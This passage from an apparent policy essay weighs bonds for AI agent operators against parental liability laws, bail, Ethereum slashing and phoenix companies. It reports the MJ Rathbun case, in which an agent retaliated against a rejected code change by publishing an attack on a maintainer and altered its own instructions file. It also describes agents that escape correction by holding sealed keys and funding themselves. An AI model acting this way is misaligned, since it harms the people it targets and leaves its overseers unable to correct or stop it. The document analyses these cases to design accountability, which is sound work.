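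OpenAI told the government about the break-in 83 days after it happened, and at least 29 days after recording it. During those 29 days, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, but no such rule applied. California's rule would probably not have covered the breach even if the portal had existed, because it mainly concerns incidents that cause death or injury, or that show a greatly increased risk of catastrophe.

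OpenAI has given two explanations for the four-week delay. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The second explanation accounts better for OpenAI's choice of mailbox than for the length of the delay.

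Nothing published so far shows that OpenAI delayed because it feared liability. Kwon's explanations came after the prime minister had publicly criticised the company, so they are not independent evidence. The released emails and texts are mostly about how Australian officials responded, and contain little about what OpenAI's staff were discussing in August. They do show that the victim had its own reasons for discretion. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement.

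OpenAI chose to look for incidents, which counts against the simplest version of Arlen's argument. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and says it is spending over $500,000 a day on computing for the review. But it began looking only after the attack on Hugging Face. By then it had reason to expect that outsiders would look for other incidents, and that hiding one would harm the company.

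Reporting exposed OpenAI to legal risk. The Australian government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the agent's actions were a crime, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government may refer the matter to the police. OpenAI might have avoided all of this by saying nothing. The company has since promised to notify affected parties immediately, and it supports mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. It told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

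If OpenAI had posted a bond covering the portal, an ordinary discount for self-reporting would have given it little reason to send the email. Suppose the agency had a 5% chance of discovering the breach on its own. Reporting would then have been cheaper only if the discount was at least 95%, or if the penalty for knowingly concealing a breach was at least twenty times the penalty for a reported one.

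## Evidence from laws that make parents pay for their children's offences

Agent bonds are so new that there is hardly any evidence on how operators respond to losing one. Laws that make parents pay when their children break the law are much older and deal with a similar situation. A fifteen-year-old who smashes a shop window usually can't pay for it. His parents have some money and some control over him, so making them pay might compensate the shopkeeper and lead them to watch him more closely. *Parental Blame Frame* (Wellman, Brank and Hazen, 2017) reports that every American state has such a law, and that the legislative history of some of these laws mentions both aims.

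### Three ways to hold parents responsible

A victim who wanted money from a child's parents traditionally had to prove that the parents' own negligence caused the harm. Brank and Scott (2012) write in *The Historical, Jurisprudential, and Empirical Wisdom of Parental Responsibility Laws* that this was difficult because showing that the child had done the damage wasn't enough. Legislatures have since added three easier ways to make parents pay.

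| Kind of law | What the parent must have done | What the parent faces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liability | Nothing beyond being the parent | Damages, usually capped | Idaho: up to $2,500 for losses that a child living at home wilfully causes |
| Criminal liability | Encouraged the offence or neglected the child's supervision | A fine, probation or jail | Mississippi: up to $1,000 and a year in jail for wilfully contributing to a child's delinquency |
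| Court-ordered involvement | Often nothing | Parenting classes, court costs, attendance at hearings | Jacksonville, Florida: $100 if a child breaks curfew, or a class or community service instead |

Civil liability is the closest to a bond with strict forfeiture, but the amounts are small. Brank and Scott give a usual range of a few hundred to about two thousand dollars. *Parental Responsibility Laws*, a mid-1990s survey by the US Justice Department's juvenile justice office, reports an average maximum of $4,100 and lists several states with no limit. If a teenager might do $50,000 of damage and the cap is $2,000, his parents have little financial reason to prevent more than the first $2,000 of it. Courts can sometimes order parents to pay much more under other laws. In Michigan, the parents of a boy who vandalised a high school and set several fires in it had to pay more than $700,000 in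 restitution.

Criminal laws can punish parents who did nothing to encourage their child's offence. In 1996 a jury in St. Clair Shores, Michigan, took 15 minutes to convict Susan and Anthony Provenzino of failing to "exercise reasonable control" over their 16-year-old son. He had committed burglary, sold marijuana and once attacked his father with a golf club. The court fined the parents $100 each and charged them another $1,000 in fees.

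New Jersey's 2026 law is narrower. It applies when a child damages property or incites a public brawl, but New Jersey 101.5 reports that the parent must have shown "willful or wanton disregard" in supervising the child. A parent who tried to keep a teenager at home and failed should not be guilty. A parent found guilty faces up to six months in jail or a $1,000 fine. *Parents held responsible for their kids’ crimes under new laws* (Watford, 2026) reports that a Louisiana law, in effect since August 2026, lets courts fine parents up to $5,000 if a child aged 14 or older is convicted of threatening a school. Louisiana could already imprison some parents for up to ten years when a child under 17 took part in a violent felony.

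Some laws combine a penalty with a parenting programme. In Oregon, a parent can commit an offence if a child under 15 breaks the law, violates a curfew or misses school. Oregon Revised Statutes' *Failing to supervise a child* lets the court discharge a parent who completes a parenting course, but the court can suspend the sentence for this purpose only once. Britain's Anti-Social Behaviour Act 2003 widened the circumstances in which a court could send parents to classes or counselling. An equivalent rule for AI agents would return part of an operator's bond once the operator had installed better controls.

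### What researchers know about the effects

No rigorous study has tested whether parental responsibility laws reduce youth crime. In 2012, Brank and Scott found no systematic test of the laws' effectiveness. Asked about the evidence in 2026, Eve Brank, a psychologist who has studied these laws for decades, told Watford, "We just don't know."

The older figures cited for and against these laws are weak evidence. Paul Alexander, a judge in Toledo, Ohio, followed more than 1,000 prosecutions for contributing to a child's delinquency between 1937 and 1946, about half of them against parents. Three-quarters of the parents pleaded guilty or were convicted, and a quarter of those went to prison. The number of parents arrested kept rising, and Alexander concluded that punishing parents did nothing to curb delinquency. But he had no comparison group, and arrests could have risen because the police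 were looking harder.

A federal study in 1963 found slightly more juvenile delinquency in 16 states that held parents civilly liable for their children's offences than in the country as a whole. States with more youth crime may have been more likely to pass these laws, so the comparison doesn't show that the laws failed.

On the other side, the mayor of Silverton, Oregon, a town of 6,400 people, reported a 44.5% fall in juvenile crime soon after it made failure to supervise a child an offence in 1995. That is a large fall, but towns tend to pass such laws after an unusually bad spell, and crime often falls in the next few months anyway. The mayor may also have wanted the new law to look successful.

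Evidence about parenting classes is mixed. Brank and Scott cite an intensive probation programme that tried to improve relationships between parents and children but did not significantly change the main family measures. Cavanagh (2025), in *Detroit Parents Face Fines If Their Children Break Curfew*, writes that family programmes teaching parenting strategies improve outcomes for young people who have been through the courts. Both could be true, as the programmes differ. Neither finding shows whether fear of a fine makes parents do better.

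### Laws that officials rarely use

For *An Empirical Study of Parental Responsibility Laws*, Harris (2006) surveyed police chiefs and prosecutors across Oregon, which had adopted one of the broadest such laws a decade earlier. About a third of the cities in her survey also had their own parental ordinances. Most officials said they seldom issued citations and that formal prosecutions were uncommon. A local blog post, Peoria Chronicle's *Parental responsibility laws largely unenforced, likely unconstitutional*, quotes her conclusion that the laws are "rarely, if ever, enforced in most places". But she found that the laws made strict enforcement of curfews more likely.

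For *Using Mail Surveys to Assess Perceptions of Law Enforcement Officers* (2015), Brank, Hoetger and colleagues chose a small, a medium and a large community in every state, all with a parental involvement ordinance. They wrote to the police chief and a prosecutor in each community. Of the 300 officials, 92 replied: 67 police chiefs from 39 states and 25 prosecutors from 22. The full results are in Miller, Blumenthal and Chamberlain's *Handbook of Community Sentiment* (2015).

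About 49% of respondents said that nobody in their community had been charged or cited under the ordinance in the previous 30 days. Only 21% said that officials always enforced it. On a scale from 0 (not at all effective) to 4 (very effective), they rated its effect on juvenile crime at 1.41 on average. Five thought the law no longer existed, but the researchers confirmed that it did.

When officials did use the ordinances, the consequences were usually mild. Among respondents, who could name several common sanctions, 52% named court or other costs, 41% a warning, 27% a parenting class or other treatment, and 7% a criminal penalty such as imprisonment.

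These are opinions, and with a response rate of 31% they may not represent police chiefs and prosecutors generally. About half the respondents said their city kept no statistics on enforcement. Those whose cities did keep them rated the laws somewhat more effective, at 1.68 compared with 1.15. Perhaps they saw successes in the records that others missed. Officials in cities that take the laws seriously may also be more likely both to keep records and to think well of the results.

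Rare enforcement makes the expected penalty tiny, which matters for the comparison with bonds. In 2025 Detroit raised its fine for a child's first curfew violation from $75 to $250. If the police fined one parent for every 50 violations (an invented figure), the change would have raised the expected fine from $1.50 to $5 per violation. A parent who had to leave an evening shift early to keep a teenager at home would lose far more than that. We would expect little response even from parents who could easily control their children. Cavanagh adds that a systematic review found no effect of youth curfews on crime, so even perfect enforcement might have kept teenagers at home without reducing crime. A bonded promise about an agent can fail in the same way if the forbidden action isn't closely connected to the harm.

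The record of these laws neither supports operator bonds nor counts much against them, because hardly anyone has tried the penalty at a strength where it could be expected to work. It does give a reason to worry about designs that depend on an official deciding to punish somebody. Public support for holding parents responsible is high in general, at around 70% in one national survey, but Wellman and colleagues report that it drops when people read about a particular family. Police chiefs deal only with particular families, so they may be reluctant to punish too. Hua and colleagues' smart contract avoids this reluctance by paying automatically once a verifier finds a violation, though a user still has to file the claim.

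The penalty may also fall on whoever is easiest to find. In Brank, Hoetger and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents said the mother alone was cited most often, 22% said both parents, and fewer than 3% said the father alone. The survey can't show how much of this reflects single mothers and how much reflects officers who cite only one parent. Either way, a father who isn't cited has little reason to change his behaviour. Similarly, if only the operator posts a bond, the developer has little reason to change its own.

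Brank and Lane (2008) interviewed young offenders in residential facilities. Most said that their parents were not at all responsible for their crimes, but most also said they would have been less likely to commit those crimes if they had known that their parents would be punished. This is easy to say afterwards, and they might have offended anyway even if they had known about such a law. But if it is true, the penalty could deter children without any parental control, even when the parents have no idea where they are. A bond would work in this way only if the AI agent cared about its operator's losses.

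### Gun storage and bail

Most parental responsibility laws leave parents to work out how to prevent any offence a child might commit, but gun-storage laws require a specific precaution, which is to keep loaded guns where children can't get them. By the mid-1990s at least nine American states had made it a crime to store a loaded gun where a minor could reach it. Some of these laws increased the penalty if the child then hurt somebody, and excused the owner if the child had broken in to get the gun. OJJDP also counted 13 states that punished adults who knew their child had a gun unlawfully and did nothing about it.

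A locked cabinet works while the parent is asleep or at work, and it doesn't require the child to obey. It is a highly effective control, as is removing an agent's access to the customer database.

The evidence is also better. *The Science of Gun Policy*, a review of studies by the American research institute RAND, gives its highest rating to the evidence that child-access laws reduce firearm suicides and accidental shootings among young people. It relies on studies that follow changes over time, which avoids the main weakness of the 1963 comparison of states. These studies still have difficulty separating the effect of a storage law from other changes in the same state, and they measure injuries and deaths, not fear of punishment. Some parents may have locked up their guns because publicity about the law made them think about the danger. Parents already have a very strong motive to keep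 their own children alive, so the fine may have added little.

Courts have recently used ordinary criminal law to punish parents severely for this specific kind of failure. In 2024 Jennifer and James Crumbley were convicted of involuntary manslaughter after their son killed four people at a Michigan high school. Colin Gray received a 15-year sentence in Georgia, where prosecutors argued that he had given his son the gun used in another school shooting. These cases are too few and too extreme to show what an ordinary penalty would do, but they concern something the parents could have controlled.

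Commercial bail is a closer match for operator collateral, because the third party is a business. A defendant who can't afford bail pays a fee to a bond dealer, who promises to pay the court the full amount if the defendant doesn't turn up for trial. If the dealer charges $1,000 for each $10,000 bond, it loses money when more than one client in ten disappears for good, even before paying staff. So dealers have reason to turn away risky clients, remind the others of their court dates and ask relatives to pledge property. If a client runs, the dealer can hire a bounty hunter to bring the client back in time to avoid paying the court.

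*The Fugitive* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2004) compared felony defendants in large American counties who had used a bond dealer with similar defendants released on a promise to return. Those with a dealer were 28% less likely to miss their trial, and those who did miss it were 53% less likely to stay at large for a long time. Together, these figures imply that their chance of becoming long-term fugitives was about two-thirds lower.

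That is a large difference, but the courts did not assign defendants at random. Helland and Tabarrok matched them on recorded characteristics such as the type of offence, and dealers may notice signs of reliability that the records leave out. Some of the effect could come from dealers picking people who would have returned anyway. A defendant also has a reason of his own to return, because his mother may lose the house she pledged if he runs, and he probably cares about that. An AI agent has no family whose property is at risk, and its operator usually cannot undo a violation by catching it afterwards.

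Still, bail is the best evidence here that a firm with money at risk can influence someone else's conduct. Bail bond dealers face frequent forfeiture for a clearly defined event, and they can take specific steps to prevent it. Neither is true of most parents who might be fined under a general supervision law.

### How operators differ from parents

Some parents have very little control. Brank and Scott describe Anne, a single mother in Davenport, Iowa, whose son Nicholas was 6 feet 2 inches tall, weighed 200 pounds and kept getting into trouble with the police. The city sent her a warning and later a second citation, and she took a parenting class and paid for his drug rehabilitation. Iowa's supreme court struck down the part of the city's ordinance that presumed parents had failed to exercise control if their child offended twice. It reasoned that delinquency has many causes and that experts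 disagree about them.

Brank and Scott compare such penalties to cutting a professor's pay whenever a student fails. The comparison is a good argument against blaming the parent, but a weaker one against making the parent pay. For deterrence, it is enough that the parent can reduce the risk with less burden than the harm this prevents, even if friends and neighbourhood influence the child more. It is doubtful that Anne could have done so, since she had already tried.

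A penalty on operators is more promising than one on parents, because an operator can replace an agent with a more cautious one, or decline to run it if the expected penalties make it unprofitable. Anne had no equivalent options with her son Nicholas. Brank and Scott draw a related contrast between employers, whose liability arises from a limited relationship they chose to enter, and parents, who face burdens they could not have foreseen.

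Operators have another advantage over parents because they can test many copies of an agent in the same situation before deploying it. After deployment, copying becomes a disadvantage, because a fault can appear in every copy at once, whereas a child's bad judgment is mostly limited to that child.

**Switching off and retraining.** Operators can also stop an agent more easily than parents can stop a child, at least when there is time to act. A grounded teenager may sneak out, but an operator can normally revoke an agent's credentials without having to negotiate. An operator that rents its model is no better off than a parent when it comes to retraining. Both can set rules for now, but neither can do much to change the earlier training or upbringing.

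Evidence from parents is also harder to apply to firms because parents have motives other than money. Most already want to keep their children out of trouble, so a $250 fine adds little. A firm that mainly wants profit may have few reasons to protect strangers until it has to pay for harming them. If so, a penalty could change the firm's conduct more than the parent's. But when a penalty is too small or too unlikely to deter, many parents still take precautions because they care about their children, while a firm would skip them.

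A child may also behave well because he fears punishment himself, wants his parents' approval, or would feel sorry if his mother had to pay. Parental liability adds to these motives, while an operator's bond may be the only financial incentive attached to an agent's conduct. This is a reason to doubt that a bond would work as well as parental liability, even with the same penalty and quality of supervision.

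Posting the money in advance avoids some of the practical problems with fining parents. Cavanagh's research finds that parents, particularly disadvantaged ones, often don't know the juvenile justice laws, and a penalty can't deter someone who has never heard of it. An operator that has posted a $100,000 bond knows the penalty exists. Marc Levin of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, also objects that fining a poor family may leave the parent with less money for childcare or lead them to work another evening shift. A bond can similarly tie up money that a small operator would have spent on better controls, but a court doesn't have to pursue the operator for payment.

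Brank and Scott propose testing parental sanctions by randomly assigning parents to a fine, a parenting class, community service or nothing. This experiment would be easier to run on operators. A platform that hosts bonded agents could randomly require larger bonds from some operators than from others, then check every log for violations instead of waiting for users to complain. The platform would need roughly 3,800 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 3% to 2%, and more if each operator ran many jobs, because one operator's jobs tend to go wrong for the same reasons.

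## Careless, complicit and absent operators

A bond can change an agent's conduct only if the operator pays attention, would rather avoid violations, and can still step in. A careless operator could prevent a violation but isn't paying attention. A complicit operator either wants the violation because it gains from it, or avoids finding out about it. An absent operator has died, dissolved or lost access to the agent, or can't be found and made to act. A larger bond may get a careless operator's attention, but it deters a complicit one only if the expected forfeiture exceeds the gain. It has no effect on an operator that has died or dissolved.

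The earlier model of precautions doesn't cover carelessness, because in it the operator knows how often its agent would break a promise. Suppose the true risk is 10%, but an operator that has never checked believes it is 0.1%. With good controls (k = 0.5 per $1,000) and certain detection, a well-informed operator starts spending on precautions once the bond exceeds $20,000. The misinformed operator spends nothing until the bond exceeds $2 million, so telling it the true risk would have the same effect on its spending as multiplying the bond by 100.

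### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change request to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, offering a small performance improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the task was open only to human contributors. The agent researched Shambaugh, published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him, and linked to it in a reply to the closed request.

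Shambaugh's series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) includes an anonymous statement from the agent's operator. The operator set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, and had instructions to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and schedule its own work. It also had to blog often, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

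The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. When the agent later reported negative feedback, the operator told it to act more professionally and, by their own account, said nothing else.

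The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not back down when it was right. Its only firm rules were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the usual tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training.

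The operator took precautions against some risks. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. An operator who could arrange this could also have required approval before the agent published anything about a named person. That would have taken little effort, so even a modest bond might have prompted it.

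The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the operator has not explained why. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. Activity records in The Shamblog show that the agent worked for 59 hours, day and night, and that the attack came eight hours in. The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed up. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, its GitHub account became inactive.

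Nobody has verified the operator's statement. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post while posing as an AI. The last two possibilities, which total 25%, would not be cases of carelessness.

A bond has one advantage over a lawsuit here, because a smart contract can take an anonymous operator's collateral. But Hua and colleagues' system would not have paid Shambaugh, because he was not the agent's user. And no program could reliably decide whether a post is defamatory, so the bond would have to back a simpler promise, such as never publishing a person's name without recorded approval.

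### Stakes lost by mistake

Ethereum has several years of records on who loses a stake and why. Its validators are computers that propose and vote on new blocks of transactions, and each normally has 32 ether locked up as its stake. The network slashes a validator that signs two contradictory messages, such as votes for two different versions of the same block.

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counts 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023, 230 for contradictory votes and 18 for contradictory block proposals. The network identified 81% of the violations within ten slots, or about two minutes. By February 2024, 414 of the roughly 1.17 million validators ever deposited had been slashed, according to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*. In eth2book's *Slashing*, Benjamin Edgington gives a deliberate attack in April 2023 as the only known exception to the usual cause.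 As far as he can determine, every other slashing happened because an operator ran the same validator's keys on two machines. Consensys, which runs validators for customers, believed that all 414 were operational errors, which overlooks at least the April 2023 attack.

Many of these operators may have been trying to be careful. Edgington suggests that they wanted a backup in case the first machine failed. A validator that goes offline incurs only a minor penalty, so the backup exposed them to a larger loss than the one it protected against.

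Professionals make the same mistake. On 10 September 2025 Ethereum slashed 39 validators belonging to Ankr, a company that runs blockchain infrastructure. SSV Labs, which developed the software Ankr was using, reports in its *Post-Mortem* (2025) that Ankr had accidentally started a second copy of the validators during maintenance. Ankr shut the affected machines down 28 minutes after SSV Labs detected the slashings.

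These records show that operators with money at stake still make mistakes that a simple check could prevent. Consensys uses a signing program that stores recent signatures and compares each new one with them, and says it has never had a validator slashed. The records can't show how well slashing deters attackers, because mistakes would be the only remaining cause of slashing if the threat worked perfectly, but also if hardly anybody wanted to attack.

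Edgington thinks the initial penalty, once as high as 1 ether, mainly hurt small operators who had misconfigured their machines, and he has argued for removing it. It is now much smaller. Lido's *Slashing prevention*, a guide from a service that pools people's stakes, gives 0.008 ether for a 32-ether validator. A second penalty depends on how many others fail at around the same time:

min(B, 3 · S · B / T),

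where B is the validator's stake, S is the total stake of validators slashed within 18 days either side, and T is all the stake on the network. If 1% of all stake is involved, each offender loses another 3% of its own, and if a third is involved, each loses everything. For 39 validators out of about a million, the formula gives around 0.004 ether each, which is practically nothing.

Agent bonds could use a similar formula, which would give each operator a reason to avoid the model everyone else uses. But it would also punish small operators most heavily for training faults they could not correct.

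### When the bond becomes a price

Now suppose that the operator gains G from a violation. It comes out ahead on average whenever

G > d · B,

and the bond is then simply the price of breaking the promise. Imagine that a data broker offers an operator $50,000 for customer records that its agent has promised not to share. With a $100,000 bond and certain detection, the operator should refuse. If d is only 18%, its expected forfeiture is $18,000, and it makes $32,000 by selling. The bond would have to exceed about $278,000 to remove the profit.

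Control over the agent makes this worse, because it lets a complicit operator cause the violation. The operator can also lower d by installing doctored logging code, though Hua and colleagues assume it won't. If d falls to 1%, a $100,000 bond deters only violations worth less than $1,000.

An operator can also benefit from violations without ever deciding to cause one. A sales agent might bring in extra business by emailing people who had asked it not to. In the earlier model, the gain offsets part of the expected forfeiture, so the remaining risk becomes

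q* = 1 / (k · (d · B − G)).

With a $100,000 bond, certain detection and good controls, the operator reduces the risk to 2% if it gains nothing from violations and to 4% if each one earns it $50,000. Once the gain reaches $80,000, the operator spends nothing on precautions and would look careless from outside, even though a violation would still cost it more than it gained.

In a deliberate attack on Ethereum in April 2023, two validator operators gained far more than the stake they could lose. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who are brothers, targeted trading bots that buy just before a large order and sell just after it. They posted eight trades as bait, and the bots' responses went into a proposed block. An intermediary called a relay was supposed to hide the block's contents until the brothers' validator had committed to it by signing a summary. The validator signed an invalid summary,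 the relay revealed the contents anyway, and the brothers built a different block that took the bots' money.

The network slashed their validator by 1 ether, then worth about $1,800. Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial* reports a profit of $25 million, while *Post mortem* by Flashbots, which maintains the relay software, estimates about $20 million. Losing all 32 ether would have cost the brothers less than $58,000, so even total forfeiture would not have deterred them. They had also planned the attack. The attacker registered the validator on 16 March, more than two weeks before the attack, and Protos reports that the brothers had already set up two companies to run their validators.

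The brothers' criminal trial in 2025 ended with a deadlocked jury, and a federal judge, Jessica Clarke, acquitted them on 16 November 2026, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026). She found that prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. Protos' *Code is Law* notes that she did not decide whether the scheme was moral or broke other laws. A bond's designer therefore can't assume that a court will punish misconduct that the bond is too small to deter.

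### Wilful blindness and the excuse of autonomy

Some operators gain from a violation and arrange not to hear about it. Many legal systems treat a person who deliberately avoids confirming a strong suspicion as if he knew the truth. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that this requires the defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

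MJ Rathbun's operator probably didn't meet the first condition before the attack, as nothing published shows that they expected it. They had also given themselves an easy way to follow the agent's work through its blog. Telling the agent not to ask before responding looks more like negligence. Once the agent reported the backlash, the operator knew there was a problem, and leaving the agent running was closer to complicity.

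Strict forfeiture avoids these questions because it depends only on what the agent did. Under a fault-based rule, the operator might argue that the agent acted on its own. A comment from MJ Rathbun's account made a version of this argument, asking what an operator could do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The operator could have revoked the agent's access to GitHub or switched it off. The comment also claimed that a boss who gives guidance only after the misconduct bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, which seems backwards. Shambaugh found the comment confused and gave it little weight.

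An agent's autonomy is a weak excuse when the fault lies in how the operator set it up. The operator could have anticipated that an agent with a combative personality and unrestricted access to a blog might attack somebody, even without foreseeing this particular post. California's AB 316 already rules out autonomy as a defence.

The agent's changes to its own instructions are harder to deal with. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to edit the file, and the operator said they didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator and the agent each wrote some of the file. Under a fault rule, an operator could blame any damaging line on the agent. One answer is to require operators to keep every version of the instructions and to count any missing version against them, much as Hua and colleagues do with missing logs.

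### Agents whose operators are gone

An operator may also lose control of an agent that keeps working. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes three ways this could happen on a blockchain: the owner dies, the owner loses the key that controls the agent, or the agent belongs to an online organisation whose members stop voting.

An agent can keep running without its operator if it holds its own money and keys. Some processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. An agent can generate its private key there, so that nobody else, including the person who launched it, can copy the key or sign payments with it. The agent then needs no further help as long as it earns enough to pay for its computing. If its money runs out, it stops, but anyone can restart it by sending more.

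Spore.fun, launched in 2024, works partly in this way. As Hu and Fangting describe it, its agents run on language models, hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to fund themselves, and create successor agents. Some have survived market pressure while others have died out, and some have exploited quirks in the platform's rules. This shows that agents can hold money and cover their own costs, but much of the rest of their argument is deliberate speculation.

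| Element | Status |
|---|---|
| Blockchain programs that their authors cannot recall | Built; stopping one in 2016 took a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network |
| Agents with sealed keys that pay for their own computing | Built, in Spore.fun |
| Standard identities for agents, and wills for digital tokens | Published as Ethereum proposals in 2025 |
| Agents that drift from their purpose for decades after the owner dies | Speculation |
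| ERC-42424, a standard requiring every agent to have a human owner and an heir | Fiction, with a date of 20 February 2035 |
| An agent that invents a human owner in order to inherit itself | A scenario from a role-play with language models |

"Unstoppable" is too strong a word for even a sealed agent, because it still depends on other people. Somebody can unplug the computer that holds its processor, and if it rents its model, the developer can cut it off. It may be able to move to another host, so one refusal might not stop it.

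Hu and Fangting worry most about the loss of correction. Suppliers replace the agent's model, its memory fills up, and markets reward whatever keeps it funded, while nobody checks whether it still does what its owner wanted. A bond cannot help, because nobody steps in when the money is lost. If the bond came out of the agent's own wallet, forfeiture might leave the agent unable to pay for computing, which would be closer to disabling it than deterring it.

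An operator's absence also undermines the bond as compensation. In Hua and colleagues' system, a missing log counts against the operator, so an absent operator loses every claim against it, including false ones. Dishonest users could empty the reserve and get their claim bonds back. The agent would then keep operating with no collateral to back its promise.

### Registration, renewal and suspension

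Shambaugh has called for rules that identify AI agents, trace them to their owners and make platforms enforce this. If agents had to be registered under a named human, he could have found MJ Rathbun's operator and perhaps sued. The operator might also have been more careful, since people who experiment anonymously can embarrass others without risking their own reputations. This kind of registration provides what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. A registry could keep the name private until a claim succeeds, which would preserve some of the benefits of anonymity.

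A name in a registry doesn't prove that the person named is alive or paying attention. The name may also belong to someone who was paid to lend it. In Hu and Fangting's last scenario, an agent buys identity credentials on a grey market, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and registers a fictitious owner with perfect paperwork. No agent is known to have done this, but a dishonest human could do much the same today. Their fictional standard also transfers an agent automatically when its owner dies, which gives thieves a reason to fake the owner's death.

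Renewal deals with absence more directly. The operator would have to confirm at regular intervals that it was still in charge, and the agent would lose permission to work if the operator didn't. The collateral should stay locked for a while after that, or victims of violations in the agent's last few weeks would have nothing to claim. If operators renew monthly and one disappears at a random moment, its agent runs without an operator for 15 days on average. Weekly renewal cuts that to three and a half days but causes more accidental suspensions. An operator that forgets one renewal in a hundred has an 11% chance of missing at least one a year if it renews monthly and a 41% chance if it renews weekly. Reminders and a short grace period would help prevent these suspensions.

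The confirmation also has to come from a person. A signature proves only that the signer has the key, and an operator could easily write a script to sign every month, or let the agent sign. A stricter renewal could require the operator to review a few of the agent's recent actions, which might also catch carelessness, although people may click through it as they do with other approvals. For an agent in sealed hardware, the operator has to build in the requirement before launch, because nobody can add it afterwards.

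None of this works on an agent that ignores the rules, as Hu and Fangting acknowledge of their own standard. Others then have to refuse it service, with websites delisting the agent and issuers of digital currencies freezing its funds. Hu and Fangting compare this to controlling an invasive species at the border.

GitHub was in the best position to enforce a bond requirement on MJ Rathbun. No single model company saw all of the agent's work, and if one had cut the agent off, its operator would have switched to a competitor. But the agent's code, comments and blog posts all went through GitHub, which could have suspended the account for having no bond. GitHub would first have had to know that the account belonged to an agent. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed a suspicious row of crustacean emoji on the profile, a habit among OpenClaw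 users, but other operators could leave the emoji out.

Hosts also need a reason to comply, because a computing company that earns $200 a month from an unbonded agent will keep hosting it unless the expected penalty is higher. If the law penalises only missed suspensions, hosts will suspend anyone they are unsure about, including bonded agents and humans whose writing resembles an agent's. A public register that hosts can check automatically would reduce those errors for agents that identify themselves. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's computer has no computing host to suspend it, so the duty would have to fall on the platforms and payment companies it uses.

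## Shell companies that abandon a forfeited stake

An operator can register under a real name and answer every letter, yet have no assets beyond its bond. Suppose somebody sets up a company, locks $50,000 as its bond and gives it no other money. Its agent does $500,000 of harm, the victims take the bond, and the company closes. A week later the same person registers a second company and runs the same agent with the same instructions. That person is a phoenix operator, someone who abandons a legal entity after a loss and resumes the same business in a new one.

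In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. A "disappearing defendant" isn't caught, which lowers the attribution probability, d, while a judgment-proof defendant can't pay, which lowers the amount at stake. A phoenix operator creates some of both problems, because victims can find the company but not a defendant with money.

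### What a prepaid bond fixes

The judgment-proof problem affects companies as much as people. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Since the utility can lose only $100 million, it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on operating it safely.

A company can also choose how little it owns. It can pay out its profits as soon as it earns them, or pledge everything it has to a friendly lender, who then gets paid before any victim. A prepaid bond defeats both moves, because the money leaves the company's control before the agent starts work.

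Maritime law deals with the same problem. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that because a shipowner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A bond likewise pays the victim whether or not the owner turns up.

Prepayment also removes one motive for closing the company, because closing can avoid an unpaid fine but can't recover a forfeited bond. Closing still lets the owner avoid paying for the harm above the bond, which is $450,000 in the example, and escape the bad record and any duty to refill the reserve.

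### When it pays to abandon a company

The earlier condition for a profitable violation, G > d · B, needs two more terms here. As an illustration, assume that the owner takes the gain, G, out of the company before anyone proves what happened. Let S be the cost of setting up a new entity, and V the value of the old name, meaning the customers and good record that a new company would lack. The violation pays on average if

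G > d · (B + S + V).

Suppose the bond is $50,000, a new company costs $1,000, and the chance of forfeiture is 80%. A new shell company has no reputation to lose, so its owner's expected loss is 0.8 × $51,000, or $40,800. If misconduct gains him $60,000, he comes out $19,200 ahead on average, and he can repeat it with a new company each time. If the company also stands to lose a reputation worth $200,000, the expected loss rises to 0.8 × $251,000, or $200,800, which far exceeds the gain.

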